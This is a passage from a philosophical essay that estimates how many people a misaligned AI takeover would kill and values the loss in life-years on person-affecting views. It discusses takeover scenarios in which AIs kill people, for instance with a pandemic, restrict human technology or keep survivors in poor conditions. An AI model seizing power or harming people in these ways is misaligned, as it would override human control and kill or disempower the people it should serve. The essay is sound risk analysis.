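Greenblatt puts the chance of at least a weak motive at about 85%, and the chance that such a motive wouldn't protect people at about 20%. It could fail if the AIs were so impatient that a month's delay mattered greatly to them, or if rival AIs were racing each other and none could slow down without falling behind. They might also never get round to protecting people, as human organisations rarely do a good job on tiny priorities that need few resources. Multiplying 85% by 80% gives roughly a 70% chance that the motive exists and suffices. Greenblatt then improves the odds a little, partly because he sees a 30% chance of a much stronger motive. He ends up with a 25% chance that expansion kills a large fraction of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone. With some deaths from milder outcomes added, he expects expansion to kill about 30%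 of people.

The second cause of death is the takeover itself. AIs might kill many people, for instance with a pandemic, to make victory more likely or to hold on to power, and failed attempts could kill many more. Weaker AIs are more dangerous in this respect because they would find it harder to win without killing people. Assuming expansion doesn't cause extinction, Greenblatt expects the takeover to kill about 25% of people, with a 5% chance that it kills everyone. A weak motive to spare people would help much less during a takeover, because sparing them might make the AIs lose rather than just delay them by a month.

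Finally, AIs might actively want to kill people or do something equivalent to killing them. People feature heavily in AI training, so a misaligned AI could end up with strange preferences about them. Greenblatt considers this unlikely, giving it an 8% chance of causing many deaths and a 4% chance of causing extinction.

Combining the three causes, he estimates a roughly 25% chance of extinction. In the other 75% of cases about 35% of people die, so on average about half the population is killed.

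Most of the optimism in this estimate comes from the 85%, and Greenblatt gives two possible reasons AIs would be motivated to keep people alive. They might care slightly about people for their own sake, or somebody else might reward them for it, such as aliens they expect to meet. The reward might even come from a distant civilisation that they can never contact but whose choices they can predict, an idea known as acausal trade. In the discussion under *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt later put the chance that AIs care enough for people's own sake at 35%, and the chance that trade would give them enough incentive at 75%. If those were independent, the chance of at least one would be 84%, close to his original 85%. But he accepts that they are correlated, which makes the combined chance lower. He also raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion kills more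 than half of humanity to about 35%.

Many readers will give little weight to bargains with aliens. For someone who gives them none, only the 35% remains, and a rough rerun of Greenblatt's method raises the expected deaths from half of humanity to about three-quarters.

### Would AIs care at all?

One commenter under *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* accepts the argument's structure but puts the chance that AIs would care about people even slightly at no higher than 10% to 15%. Most of this comes from possible trade with aliens, and only about 1% from preferences that AIs pick up in training. The commenter reasons that developers who could make an AI keep valuing people after it became superintelligent would probably have avoided a takeover. Changing only this estimate in Greenblatt's method gives expected deaths of roughly 90%.

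Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, hold a similar view. In a question-and-answer session with the podcast *Bankless*, Yudkowsky agrees that an AI would need to care only a tiny amount to spare humanity. But he thinks making it care even that much is as hard as making it care completely. He compares this to getting a computer to run Windows 11 a tiny fraction of the time, which would still require someone to write all of Windows 11.

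Yudkowsky also denies that AIs would spare humanity just because they would lose little by doing so. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, he imagines AIs enclosing the Sun in a shell of solar collectors. Leaving a gap for the Earth would mean giving up about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the sunlight. He compares this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion, which he says Arnault would refuse.

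In the discussion under Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano draws the opposite conclusion from human behaviour, that an AI might spare people if it cared about them even slightly. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on things they care about only slightly, including the environment and gods they are fairly sure don't exist. Christiano still puts the chance that a takeover involves billions of deaths at around 50%. If humanity dies, he thinks the most likely reason is a conflict between powerful AIs, in which a few days' advantage could decide who wins.

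The Arnault comparison is probably too pessimistic in one respect, because billions of strangers could ask him for $77, whereas AIs would have only one species of creators to consider. But AIs might have many other uses for the same resources. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes points out that someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of their fruit budget on apples. Similarly, an AI could slightly prefer a world with humans in it and still choose not to wait if waiting meant losing a galaxy. Greenblatt replies that he means a kind of caring that would lead the AI to accept small losses, much as most people wouldn't kill aliens to get their galaxy. That answers the objection, but the 85% then has to be the probability of this kind of caring, which seems harder to be confident about than a vague fondness for people.

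Even an AI that really cared about humans might harm them. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares note that people who love nature might still edit out agonising parasites if they could. Similarly, an AI that wanted to preserve humans might also want to edit them. Greenblatt counts drastic changes without consent as deaths, so anyone who finds this outcome likely should raise Greenblatt's estimate.

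### Half of humanity or nearly all of it

John-Clark Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, expects a takeover to kill about 89% of people, but he thinks either few people would die or nearly all would. If AIs started boiling the oceans, people would fight back, and either they would win early or the AIs would exterminate them to remove the threat. Armies, hospitals and power grids limit the damage from a disaster until they fail, after which deaths can rise suddenly. Levin compares this to plane crashes. Most airliner accidents kill nobody, about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and only a small minority kill roughly 35% or 50% of the passengers. He also doubts that a hostile AI would calmly weigh what it would lose by sparing people, since today's models often defy humans when they have slipped into an irrational or malicious persona.

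Levin's 89% isn't directly comparable with Greenblatt's 50%. Levin gives a 29% chance that superintelligence kills everyone or keeps a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. If the first two outcomes are always takeovers, the third never is, and the second kills half of all people on average, then the average share of people killed in a takeover is 33/37, or 89%. But AIs could seize power without killing many people. If a third of Levin's low-death outcomes were takeovers, the average would fall to 57%, not far from Greenblatt's figure. So the two may disagree less about how dangerous AIs are than about whether a takeover that kills few people is at all likely.

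Some older work supports separating loss of control from mass death. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas Groff (2023) looked at precedents and analogies for superhuman AI, such as the effects of human intelligence and of corporations. Depending on how he combined them, the average chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2070 was between 0.03% and 4%. The average chance that AI would control the resources humans control now was 16% to 26%. Analogies like these are weak evidence about something unprecedented, and AI could gain control of resources without a takeover. Still, they are some reason to take seriously a world in which people survive but lose control.

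Soares argues that an AI with no interest in people at all would kill them, because it could use the energy in the Sun and the biosphere and because people who had built one superintelligence might build a rival. But he doesn't claim high confidence in ruling out a small future for humanity, in an alien zoo or on a spare asteroid converted into a computer. He hasn't thought much about which outcome is more likely, because he mostly cares about the rest of the universe. The question matters more on a person-affecting view, since the people in the zoo might include nearly everyone whose welfare counts.

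### How the survivors might live

Survivors might live out ordinary lives without the benefits of aligned AI. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* suggests that AIs could learn to respect the boundaries of existing creatures without caring much about humans. Such AIs would avoid harming people but might not cure their diseases. Survivors could try to develop cures themselves, but AIs worried about a rival superintelligence would have reason to restrict human technology.

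Estimates of deaths don't include these people. In an earlier set of guesses in the same discussion, Greenblatt said he didn't count it as killing if AIs let everyone live a normal lifespan but failed to make them immortal. That makes sense when estimating deaths, but on Bostrom's figures each of these survivors would miss out on about 1,360 years of life.

Such a life could still be good. *Gradual Disempowerment Might Not Be So Bad* (2025) argues that hardly anyone influences humanity's future even now, and that the typical person is still reasonably happy because they find meaning in work, family and hobbies. When a commenter doubted that the average life is worth living, Lewis cited a 2014 survey in which Egypt was the only country where fewer than half of respondents called themselves happy, although data from many poorer countries were missing. In *Quick polls on AGI doom*, about 80%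 of 21 respondents didn't consider disempowerment doom.

This is reasonable evidence that people can live well without power. It is weaker evidence about life after a takeover, because most people who are happy today haven't just lost half the people they knew. It also doesn't reduce the benefits people would miss, since a contented person with 40 years left could have had far more.

A better possibility is that the AIs would look after the survivors and extend their lives. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that people could live very well on a tiny share of the universe's resources. Factory-farmed animals suffer because farmers profit from them, but superintelligent AIs would have no use for human labour or bodies, so they would have no reason to treat people in ways that make them miserable. Matter and computing power would be scarce, but technology wouldn't be, because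 an AI that already knew how to reverse ageing could treat people with few extra resources. This assumes that AIs care enough to avoid humanity's extinction when doing so takes almost no resources. The essay compares this level of care to how people would probably treat a civilisation of intelligent octopuses.

In this scenario, humanity gets a tiny part of the reachable universe, and no individual can ever match the strongest AIs. A longtermist would see this as the loss of nearly everything, but for a living person who hoped for 1,400 healthy years, the outcome might be almost as good as aligned AI.

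The two views can also disagree in the other direction. In the discussion under the essay, its author accepts that a sufficiently stingy superintelligence could let everyone die and restart humanity later from genetic data and internet archives. This would preserve humanity's future, but on a person-affecting view it is about as bad as extinction, because everyone alive now would die.

Whether survivors got ordinary or extended lives would probably depend on why the AIs had spared them. Treating diseases would take little extra effort for AIs that were already sheltering billions of people, but there would be less reason to expect any help from AIs that had merely left people alone. These cases are not separated in any of the estimates of deaths.

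The worst possibility is a life worse than death. Greenblatt mentions that an AI might harm people as a threat, to extract something from whoever cared about them. Yudkowsky and Soares describe several ways an AI could half-care about people with horrible results. It might grant their spiteful and vengeful wishes along with their kind ones. Or it might put digitised human minds in a simulated world and leave them alone, so that the first to master it became dictators until the stars burned out. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations, and actually predict that AIs wouldn't keep people around at all. People also disagree about which fates are worse than death. One commenter on Greenblatt's notes expects that many religious people would rather die than have an AI upload them and trade them to aliens.

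### The ledger in life-years

These fates can be compared by counting life-years. The calculations below assume that eight billion people have an average of 40 years left, or 320 billion years of ordinary life in total. With aligned AI, the same people would have 11,200 billion years, using Bostrom's figure of 1,400 years each, which assumes that medicine stops ageing. The calculations count every year equally, whoever lives it and however late it comes. They also compare each outcome with a world in which aligned AI arrives, and that choice of baseline needs its own defence.

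Suppose that a takeover kills half of these people, as Greenblatt guesses, and that the dead are typical in age. Four billion people then lose 40 years each, a direct loss of 160 billion life-years. If the survivors live ordinary lives, they keep 160 billion life-years between them. The full loss is therefore 11,200 billion minus 160 billion, or 11,040 billion life-years, which is 69 times the direct loss. If the AIs instead give every survivor 1,400 years, only the dead lose anything, and the full loss is 5,600 billion life-years, or 35 times the direct loss.

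The table repeats the calculation with aligned AI adding only 20 years, Bostrom's more modest case. It also covers a 50% chance that aligned AI would have arrived without the takeover, with people living their ordinary 40 years if it didn't. The direct toll is 160 billion life-years in every row.

| Life with aligned AI, and its chance of arriving otherwise | Full loss if survivors live ordinary lives | Full loss if AIs extend survivors' lives |
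|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years, certain | 11,040 billion (69 times the toll) | 5,600 billion (35 times) |
| 1,400 years, 50% chance | 5,600 billion (35 times) | 160 billion (equal to the toll) |
| 60 years, certain | 320 billion (twice the toll) | 240 billion (1.5 times) |
| 60 years, 50% chance | 240 billion (1.5 times) | 160 billion (equal to the toll) |

If aligned AI would have stopped ageing and the survivors of a takeover get nothing from the AIs, the lost benefits are far larger than the direct toll. If aligned AI would have added only 20 years of life, the lost benefits at most double that toll. The length of the extension therefore matters much more than whether aligned AI was certain to arrive, at least when survivors live ordinary lives.

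In the last column of the second row, the survivors' gains cancel most of the losses of the dead. With a 50% chance of aligned AI, each person could expect an average of 720 years without a takeover. Each of the four billion dead loses those 720 years, but each survivor gains 680, because they get 1,400 years for certain. If the chance of aligned AI were below about 48.5%, a takeover that killed four billion people would increase the total number of years lived by people now alive. Hardly anyone would welcome a takeover on those terms, so this looks like a problem with adding up life-years. Someone who thinks that one person's extra centuries can't make up for another person's death could count only what the dead lose, which is 2,880 billion life-years, or 18 times the direct toll.

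The multiples can also mislead because they rise as the number of deaths falls. If a takeover killed nobody and everyone then lived an ordinary life, people would still lose 10,880 billion life-years, or 97% of what aligned AI would have given them. The total loss is a better guide to how bad an outcome is than the ratio of that loss to the direct toll.

The dispute between Greenblatt and Levin over the share of people killed has little effect on the total loss in the ordinary-lives case. Raising the share from 50% to 89% increases the direct toll by nearly 80%, but the total loss grows by only about 1%, to 11,165 billion life-years. This is because the dead and the survivors both lose the long lives, and the dead lose only their remaining 40 years on top of that. If AIs would extend survivors' lives, the same change raises the loss from 5,600 billion to nearly 10,000 billion life-years.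 Greenblatt says that moderate disagreements about fatalities probably shouldn't change what people do. On a person-affecting view, that claim is more plausible if survivors would live ordinary lives than if AIs would extend them.

Counting only years ignores their quality. If life with aligned AI were twice as good as life now, as in one of the cases Bostrom considers, the full loss in the top-left cell would double to about 22,000 billion quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs), which weight each year by its quality. Lives worse than death would count as negative. If AIs kept 1% of humanity alive for 1,400 years in conditions as bad as ordinary life is good, the loss would grow by 112 billion QALYs. That is 70% of the direct toll, but only about 1% of the full loss before doubling. The increase could be much larger if the misery were more intense or lasted longer.

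### Lewis's price for a life-year

In *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* (2018), Lewis counts only deaths and estimates a loss of 247 billion life-years, compared with 11,200 billion in the ledger. He uses his total to estimate the cost of saving a life-year by reducing the risk of extinction.

Lewis assumed a 1% risk of extinction over the century, spread evenly, or one in 10,000 each year. He also assumed that a project costing $1 billion a year would cut the century's risk by a hundredth, from 1% to 0.99%. In his model, which allowed for uncertainty in these inputs, a year of the project saved about 330,000 life-years in expectation. Dividing $1 billion by that number gives about $3,000 per life-year, but Lewis reported a mean of $9,200 and a range of $1,500 to $26,000. The mean is probably higher because the model averaged the cost per life-year over many possible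 inputs, and that cost can be extremely high in the few cases where the project achieves very little.

Lewis concluded that, on a person-affecting view, preventing extinction was good value compared with extra healthcare spending in rich countries but poor value compared with the best global health charities. In Thornley's example, a $4,500 donation gives a child 70 more years of life. That is about $64 per life-year, roughly 1/140 of Lewis's mean cost per life-year.

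Several of his inputs are now out of date, although some hardly matter. The population has grown from 7.6 billion to about eight billion, and global life expectancy has risen from 70.5 to roughly 73. Subtracting the average age from life expectancy at birth also underestimated the years people have left, because someone who has reached 38 can expect to live past the average lifespan. Using eight billion people with 40 years left each raises the number of life-years at stake by about 30%.

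Leaving out life extension was a reasonable simplification in 2018, but including it could greatly lower the cost estimate. If avoiding extinction would give people 1,400 years each, the stakes are 45 times larger and the 2018 estimate falls from $9,200 to about $200. If it would give them only 60 years each, the estimate falls to about $4,700, which wouldn't change the original conclusion.

The 1% risk looks even more dated when applied to AI. Lewis said at the time that it was conservative, and a commenter who assumed a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within 50 years got a cost of $125 per life saved, before counting any longer or better lives. The lower of Freitas Groff's averages for the chance of AI gaining control of human resources is 16% by 2070. That is about 0.3% a year, more than thirty times Lewis's annual risk. If all of that risk were takeover, and survivors lived ordinary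 lives, the $200 would fall to about $6.

It also matters that the risk is assumed to be spread evenly over the century. Lewis thought the risk was plausibly lower in 2018 and would rise later, which made prevention less valuable on views that count only people alive now, because many of them would die before the danger arrived. If advanced AI is only a few years away, most people alive now will live to be harmed or helped by it.

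None of these changes settles how much $1 billion would reduce the risk. Lewis borrowed that assumption from research on biological risks, and an AI takeover might be much easier or harder to prevent. An earlier, similar model by another group had almost the same stakes, 245 billion QALYs, but assumed a 7% risk by 2050 and much cheaper research. It gave a cost of about £2 per QALY, which one contributor later thought was too low by a factor of at least 10 to 100. Since the stakes were nearly the same, the gap between £2 and $9,200 came almost entirely from guesses about how likely the catastrophe was and how much spending would help prevent it.

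## Whether a missed benefit counts as a harm

The largest losses come from comparing a takeover with a world in which aligned AI arrives. With a different baseline, most of the loss disappears. Suppose a 35-year-old woman has 40 ordinary years ahead of her and would live another 1,400 if aligned AI stopped ageing. The table shows what she would lose in a takeover.

| What happens to her in the takeover | Compared with aligned AI | Compared with no advanced AI |
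|---|---|---|
| She dies | loses 1,400 years | loses 40 years |
| She lives out an ordinary life | loses 1,360 years | loses nothing |
| The AIs extend her life to 1,400 years | loses nothing | gains 1,360 years |

Both columns are accurate, but they suit different decisions. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to bypass surgery for a patient with severe heart disease, who might live several more months without the operation and many years if it succeeds. If the patient dies on the operating table, he has lost months compared with refusing surgery, and years compared with successful surgery. When he was deciding whether to have the operation, he stood to lose the months. But a hospital deciding whether to pay for a better surgeon, for operations that will go ahead anyway, should consider the years, because a better surgeon would save those.

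Suppose developers will build advanced AI whatever anyone else does, with a 20% risk of a takeover that kills everyone. If there is no takeover, everyone gets 1,400 years of life. A safety project that cuts the risk to 19% raises each living person's chance of the long life by one percentage point, which is worth 14 years on average. Someone who counted each death as a loss of only 40 years would put the benefit at 0.4 years, or about five months, and would badly underrate the project.

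The 14-year figure depends on what happens after people avoid the takeover. If inspectors caught a misaligned system and governments responded by permanently banning advanced AI, the people they saved would get 40 years each, and five months would be the right figure. A temporary ban would give a figure between five months and 14 years.

Choosing whether to build AI is like the patient's decision. On the same assumptions, building it gives the woman an 80% chance of gaining 1,360 years and a 20% chance of losing 40, for an average gain of 1,080 years. She gets the same answer if she uses aligned AI as the baseline. Certain success would gain her 1,360 years, and a 20% risk of losing 1,400 reduces that by an average of 280. The baseline therefore doesn't affect her decision if she uses it consistently. She would go wrong if she counted all 1,400 years as something AI might take from her and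 forgot that she would have only 40 of them without AI. The lost benefits are a strong reason to make AI safer, but not to refuse to build it.

Bostrom adds that refusing wouldn't be safe either, because people would go on dying of ordinary causes and other technologies might threaten everyone. The 40 years in the right-hand column are an estimate for a future that also has risks.

### Whether death deprives anyone of anything

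Both columns assume that dying can be bad for the person who dies, which Epicurus denied. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002) sets out his argument. Only experiences are good or bad in themselves, and anything else is bad for people only if it causes them bad experiences. Being dead is not an experience, and the dead have no experiences, so being dead is not bad for anyone, however long they would otherwise have lived. Dying painfully can still be bad on this argument.

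In his *Foreword* to a collection of essays on death, the philosopher Jeff McMahan credits Thomas Nagel with reviving the subject in 1970, after philosophers had largely neglected it for almost two thousand years. Nagel argued that things can be good or bad for people because of what they prevent. An anaesthetic is good for a surgical patient because it prevents pain. It would be bad for someone if it made them sleep through a joyful occasion, even if they were never distressed about missing it.

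On the deprivation account, death is bad in the same way, because of the good life it prevents. Fred Feldman was an early defender of this account, and Bradley (2020) writes in *How Bad Is Death?* that philosophers might consider it the received view. On the simplest version, how bad a death is depends on how the person's whole life compares with the life they would otherwise have had. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Hilda, who dies painlessly at 25. Her death is bad for her if she would otherwise have prospered for 25 more years and then suffered for five, but it may be good for her if those 25 years would have been miserable.

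The account therefore has to say what would have happened otherwise, which McMahan lists among the questions philosophers have continued to discuss. A takeover can happen only after someone has built advanced AI, so without the takeover, aligned AI might well have arrived. That is a reason to use the left-hand column when judging how bad a takeover was. But a near miss might also have frightened governments into a ban, so the expected loss lies somewhere between the two columns.

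Measuring death this way has the odd consequence that an old person can lose as much as a young one. Ordinarily, a 20-year-old who dies loses perhaps 55 years and an 80-year-old fewer than ten. If aligned AI would have given both 1,400 more years, their losses are equal. Bradley points out that on the deprivation account, the badness of a death need not depend on how good the earlier life was, so the 80-year-old's long and happy past doesn't reduce the loss. People who think an old person's death is much less tragic would have to explain why that is still true when the person would otherwise have been rejuvenated.

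An Epicurean can also ask when death is bad for the person who dies, since after death there is nobody left to be badly off. Feldman answers that it doesn't have to be bad at any particular time. "This life was worse for her than the longer one would have been" compares two whole lives and, like "six is less than seven", is true at all times if it is true at all. That comparison seems enough for choosing between policies, which is also a choice between whole lives.

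Epicurus's argument that death is nothing to us doesn't cover everything people would lose in a takeover. Survivors would still get arthritis and dementia, and many would suffer for years from diseases that aligned AI could have cured. Someone who accepts the argument should still count that suffering as a loss, though not the centuries of life that survivors would miss by dying.

### The person 800 years from now

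At the death rate behind the 1,400-year figure, somewhat more than half of people alive today would be alive in 800 years. They might remember little of their present lives and have quite different characters. In *The Time-Relative Account of Interests*, McMahan defends a theory that would make such distant years matter less to people now.

On his account, the strength of a person's present interest in a future benefit depends on the size of the benefit and on how closely the person is related to the future self who would receive it. Much of this relation consists of psychological ties, such as memories, lasting beliefs and character traits, and desires that the later self fulfils. These ties normally weaken over time.

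McMahan's main evidence comes from deaths at the start of life. If the badness of a death depended only on the good years lost, the worst time to die would be immediately after beginning to exist. The death of an embryo or fetus would then be worse for it than the death of a 20-year-old is for the 20-year-old, which is very hard to believe. McMahan argues that the fetus has more years to lose but almost no connection to the person who would live them. *Age and Death* (Millum 2015) defends this kind of view, on which death becomes worse for a child as the child's mind develops, and later becomes less bad as fewer years remain.

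For very long lives, the theory could greatly reduce the lost benefits. Suppose the woman's connection to her future self halves every 200 years, so that a year of life 800 years from now counts for a sixteenth as much as a year now. After allowing for the risk of death as well, her 1,400-year expectation would be worth about 240 years at full connection, and her 40 ordinary years would be worth 37. The long life would be about six times as valuable as the ordinary one, instead of 35 times. If the connection halved every 50 years, the figures would be 69 and 31, and the long life would be only a little more than twice as valuable. These rates are illustrative, because there is no evidence from lives this long.

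McMahan thinks some concern for your future can survive the loss of every memory. If someone were about to erase your whole psychology and then torture you, with your brain conscious throughout, he thinks it would still be rational to fear the torture. If this continuity of consciousness kept a person's concern from ever falling below 10%, the long life would be worth at least 140 years. But he doubts that continuity of consciousness alone supports much concern about benefits, especially distant ones.

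A more radical view is that the person living centuries from now would be somebody else. Harris (2002), in *A Response to Walter Glannon*, summarises Glannon's argument that extending people's biological lives would not extend their psychological lives to match, and could eventually end their personal identity. If that is right, the person alive in 800 years does not exist yet. If only existing people count, she would not count, just as a future child would not.

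The obvious reply is that the change would be gradual. At 35 the woman cares about herself at 60, at 60 she will care about herself at 90, and so on for as long as she lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes such gradual change as distinct from annihilation and preferable to it, and suggests that many people would welcome it. People already hope to develop interests they don't yet have.

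In *Prudential Longtermism*, Gustafsson and Kosonen distinguish two relations that might matter here. Connectedness is a direct link, such as remembering an earlier experience, while continuity is an overlapping chain of such links. They consider a very long-running computer simulation of a person's mind that gradually loses its memories of the original. If connectedness matters, the original person eventually has no stake in the simulation, but if continuity matters, the stake lasts as long as the chain does. They note that Derek Parfit and David Lewis, two philosophers who shaped the debate, both wavered over which relation to emphasise.

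Continuity would restore most of the lost benefits, but it isn't enough that each stage cares about the next. If a takeover kills the woman at 35, her later stages never exist, so they have no interests for the takeover to frustrate. Her concern for year 800 therefore has to come from what matters to her at 35. Suppose she cares half as much about herself in 200 years as she does about herself now, and that later self cares half as much about herself another 200 years on. If she takes on her later self's concern at half strength, she cares a quarter as much about year 400, as before. She would care fully about her distant future only if each stage cared fully about the next. Gustafsson and Kosonen allow for a multiplicative view of continuity, and accept that on this view anti-ageing medicine need not make the far future the larger part of what matters to a person.

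Ordinary lives give some reason to think the links weaken only slowly. A child of five shares few beliefs or goals with the 75-year-old she will become, who will remember very little of being five. Yet most people think a child who dies at five loses something enormous, including the later decades. Millum argues that five-year-olds already have most of the capacities that give people a substantial interest in their futures. If a strong interest survives so much change over 70 years, then a rate of halving every 50 years looks too fast. It is much harder to say whether anything similar holds over 800 years.

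### Harming people and failing to benefit them

Even if those distant years matter, nobody alive has ever had them, and people don't usually count every good thing they never received as a loss. Most people's lives would have gone better if they had been geniuses, but it seems odd to call having an ordinary mind a misfortune. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also gives the example of someone who decides to give you a winning lottery ticket but dies of a stroke before handing it over. You would have been far richer if they had lived, but it is hard to believe that their death harmed you.

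Nagel suggested that a possibility might have to be reasonably likely before missing it counts as a misfortune. *Death's Badness and Time-Relativity* defends a related view, on which death is bad for people only if it deprives them of goods it was rational for them to care about. On either view, whether missing a much longer life counts as a harm depends largely on how likely aligned AI was to stop ageing. If the chance was 1%, missing that life is much like missing a lottery win. If researchers were already giving patients rejuvenation treatments when the takeover happened, people had good reason to expect it.

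Safety researchers still need not ignore the 1% case, because someone choosing between policies can give weight to a small chance of a very long life without deciding whether missing out on it would count as a misfortune.

Barnett, who favours faster AI development, objects to treating medical progress as a gift that people can withhold without harming anyone. In his example, a gunman stops a surgeon from saving a patient's life. The gunman never touches the patient and takes nothing the patient already had, but he clearly harms the patient. Barnett thinks a government that forcibly paused AI development would do something similar. He contrasts this with someone who chooses not to work on medicine, such as a scientist who retires a year before she would have found a cure. The patients who die in the meantime have little ground for complaint against her.

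The same contrast applies to takeovers. The people killed in one are victims of harm on any ordinary understanding. Whether the survivors are harmed depends on what the AIs do. If AIs banned medical research because they feared that people would build a rival, they would be like the gunman. If they knew how to stop ageing and kept it to themselves, they might look more like a stranger who declines to give a present. But the AIs would also have taken control of the laboratories and computers, removing people's chance to develop the treatments themselves or to build an aligned system that could. Most takeovers therefore seem closer to Barnett's surgeon case than to declining to give a present.

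In Barnett's example a competent surgeon is ready to operate, but in a takeover the misaligned AI may be the system people hoped would save them. That is more like finding out that the surgeon is a murderer. The patient has also lost a successful operation only if the hospital could have found a better surgeon. If developers rushed out a dangerous system when a few more years of work would have made it safe, they deprived people of long lives, and those people have a serious complaint against them. If nobody could have built an aligned AI, the long lives were never available, and the right-hand column of the table is correct.

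On a person-affecting view that ranks outcomes only by how well people's lives go, a survivor who misses 1,360 years is equally worse off whether someone blocked the treatment or merely failed to provide it. The distinction matters to people who think the duty not to harm is stronger than the duty to help. They might care much more about the 40 years that a killing takes away than about the centuries of extended life the victim never had. But each of those 40 years would have to count 34 times as much as a missed year for the two losses to be equal. Some people would accept a ratio like that, or would say that the right not to be killed does not depend on how many years the victim loses.

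### New people who suffer

The argument so far assumes that only losses to people alive today count, which is very hard to accept for some takeovers. Suppose misaligned AIs spared everyone now alive, gave each of them 1,400 happy years, and then created a trillion new minds that spent their lives in agony. On a symmetric person-affecting view, this outcome is as good as aligned AI because the new minds don't count, and it would still be as good with a trillion trillion of them. A moral view that gives no weight to new suffering, however much there is, cannot be the whole truth about ethics.

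An asymmetric view avoids the problem but tends to become a view about preventing future suffering. The other solution is to treat concern for existing people as one part of a wider ethics.

McMahan takes this second route. He believes there are impersonal reasons to make the world better, reasons to make particular people better off, and reasons to create lives that are good for the people who live them. He also thinks it is sometimes more important to make a particular person better off than to produce the same amount of well-being impersonally. Someone who agrees can condemn the creation of the suffering minds and still count the centuries of life that every living person would lose. Bostrom also presents the person-affecting perspective as one of several, and leaves the impersonal analysis for later work.

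This answers the charge of indifference, but it makes the interests of the living much easier to outweigh. Barnett objects that there could be more than 10^23 potential people, so giving them significant moral weight would make the interests of everyone alive today negligible. Even at a billionth of a living person's weight, 10^23 potential people would count for as much as 10^14 living ones, more than ten thousand times the world's population.

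Anyone who wants the interests of living people to keep substantial weight in a decision therefore cannot simply add up all the reasons on each side. They could limit how much weight the number of people affected can add, or give each kind of reason a fixed share of influence over the decision. Any particular limit or share will look somewhat arbitrary, but people already reason a little like this about their families. A father can believe that the suffering of strangers matters a great deal, and give money to relieve it, without thinking that a large enough number of strangers would cancel what he owes his daughter.

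## How much more a very long life is worth

A remaining life of 1,400 years is 35 times as long as one of 40, but it might not be 35 times as valuable. People may care less about distant years, or think that the twelfth century of a life adds less than the first. Even modest versions of these attitudes remove most of the estimated loss, so they affect the estimate at least as much as the medical forecasts do.

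### Discounting distant years

Someone with pure time preference cares less about a benefit simply because it comes later. Bostrom models this with a constant yearly discount rate. He accounts separately for the chance of dying before a benefit arrives, so the rate covers only impatience.

Discounting future years at a yearly rate r has the same effect on their value as adding r to a person's yearly chance of dying, m. It reduces the value of the person's remaining years from 1/m to 1/(m + r), measured in years lived now. At a 3% discount rate, an ordinary life with 40 years left is worth 1/(0.025 + 0.03), or 18.2 years, and the 1,400-year life is worth 32.6 years, only 1.8 times as much.

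Bostrom also considers rates of 1.5% and 5%, at which the long life is worth about 2.5 and 1.5 times the ordinary one. Even a rate of 0.1% would reduce the multiple from 35 to 15.

At a 3% discount rate, more than 95% of the long life's value comes from its first 100 years. A guaranteed 110 years, roughly what a 150-year lifespan would give someone in their late thirties, would be worth 32.1 years, almost as much as Bostrom's 1,400 years. People who discount at this rate therefore have little reason to care whether medicine stops ageing permanently, as long as it keeps them healthy for another century.

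The multiple of 1.8 is probably too high for young adults. At a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, more than a fifth of people would die within ten years, but a healthy 35-year-old will very likely reach 75. If she were certain to live exactly 40 more years, those years would be worth 23.3 at a 3% discount rate, and the long life would be worth only 1.4 times as much.

Discounting also shrinks the gap between the full loss from a takeover and its direct death toll. Suppose again that a takeover kills half of humanity and the survivors live ordinary lives. The full loss is 69 times the direct toll when every year counts equally, but 2.6 times at a 3% discount rate.

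Philosophers disagree about whether it is reasonable to discount future years of one's own life. Henry Sidgwick argued that the mere timing of an experience is no reason to care about it less, and John Rawls agreed. On their view, a 20-year-old who discounts at 3% a year is making a mistake. She would give up a healthy year at 70 for about 12 extra weeks of life now, and would probably regret it at 70. Lewis also lists time discounting among the possibly irrational reasons for preferring a shorter, surer life in *How much life does a man need?*.

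The usual defence of impatience is that people are entitled to their preferences. David Hume thought reason alone could not condemn someone for preferring a smaller good to a larger one, and economists generally take impatience as given. The weakening psychological ties in McMahan's account are a separate reason to care less about distant years, because they depend on how much a person changes rather than how long she waits.

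People's behaviour is a poor guide to the right discount rate for a 1,400-year life. Bostrom gives the example of a swimmer who has decided to swim but hesitates to enter the cold water. A constant discount rate would have to be about 50% per minute to explain his hesitation, but he clearly cares more than that about the rest of the afternoon. Impatience over minutes or years may be an equally poor measure of how much people value the coming centuries.

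People with person-affecting views also have a reason to be cautious about discounting future years, because a good year makes someone's life better whether it comes at 40 or at 400. Someone who wants to respect people's current preferences could still discount, but needs to explain why a person's present impatience should override their own later interests.

### Diminishing returns in years

People might also value additional years less because they already have so many. Bostrom represents this with a standard function from economics, called constant relative risk aversion:

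u(x) = x^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ)

Here x is the amount of life someone gets, u(x) is its value to them, and γ (gamma) measures how quickly extra life loses value. If γ is zero, every year adds the same value. Bostrom mainly uses a γ of 0.26, based on health economics studies that typically imply a γ between 0.15 and 0.35.

With γ at 0.26 and no time discounting, the long life is worth 35^0.74, or about 14, times as much as the ordinary one. Over the whole range of estimates, the multiple runs from 10 to 21. Returns diminish slowly enough that the 1,400th year still adds about 40% as much as the 40th.

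Bostrom supports the idea with a coin flip that doubles your remaining lifespan on heads and kills you immediately on tails. Most people would refuse, and he thinks they might still refuse if heads also came with $10,000 or an extra year. Someone who valued all years equally would be indifferent to the basic bet and would take it with either bonus. With γ at 0.26, a doubled life is worth only 1.67 times as much, so refusing makes sense. A person with 40 years left would accept only if heads left them with at least 102 years.

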